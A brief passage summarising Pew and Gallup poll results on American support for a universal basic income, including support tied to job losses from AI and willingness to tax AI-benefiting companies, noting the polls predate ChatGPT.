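In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 54% of Americans opposed paying every adult $1,000 a month and 45% were in favour. In a 2017 Gallup poll, 48% supported a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. About 80% of those supporters wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. Both polls predate ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed considerably.
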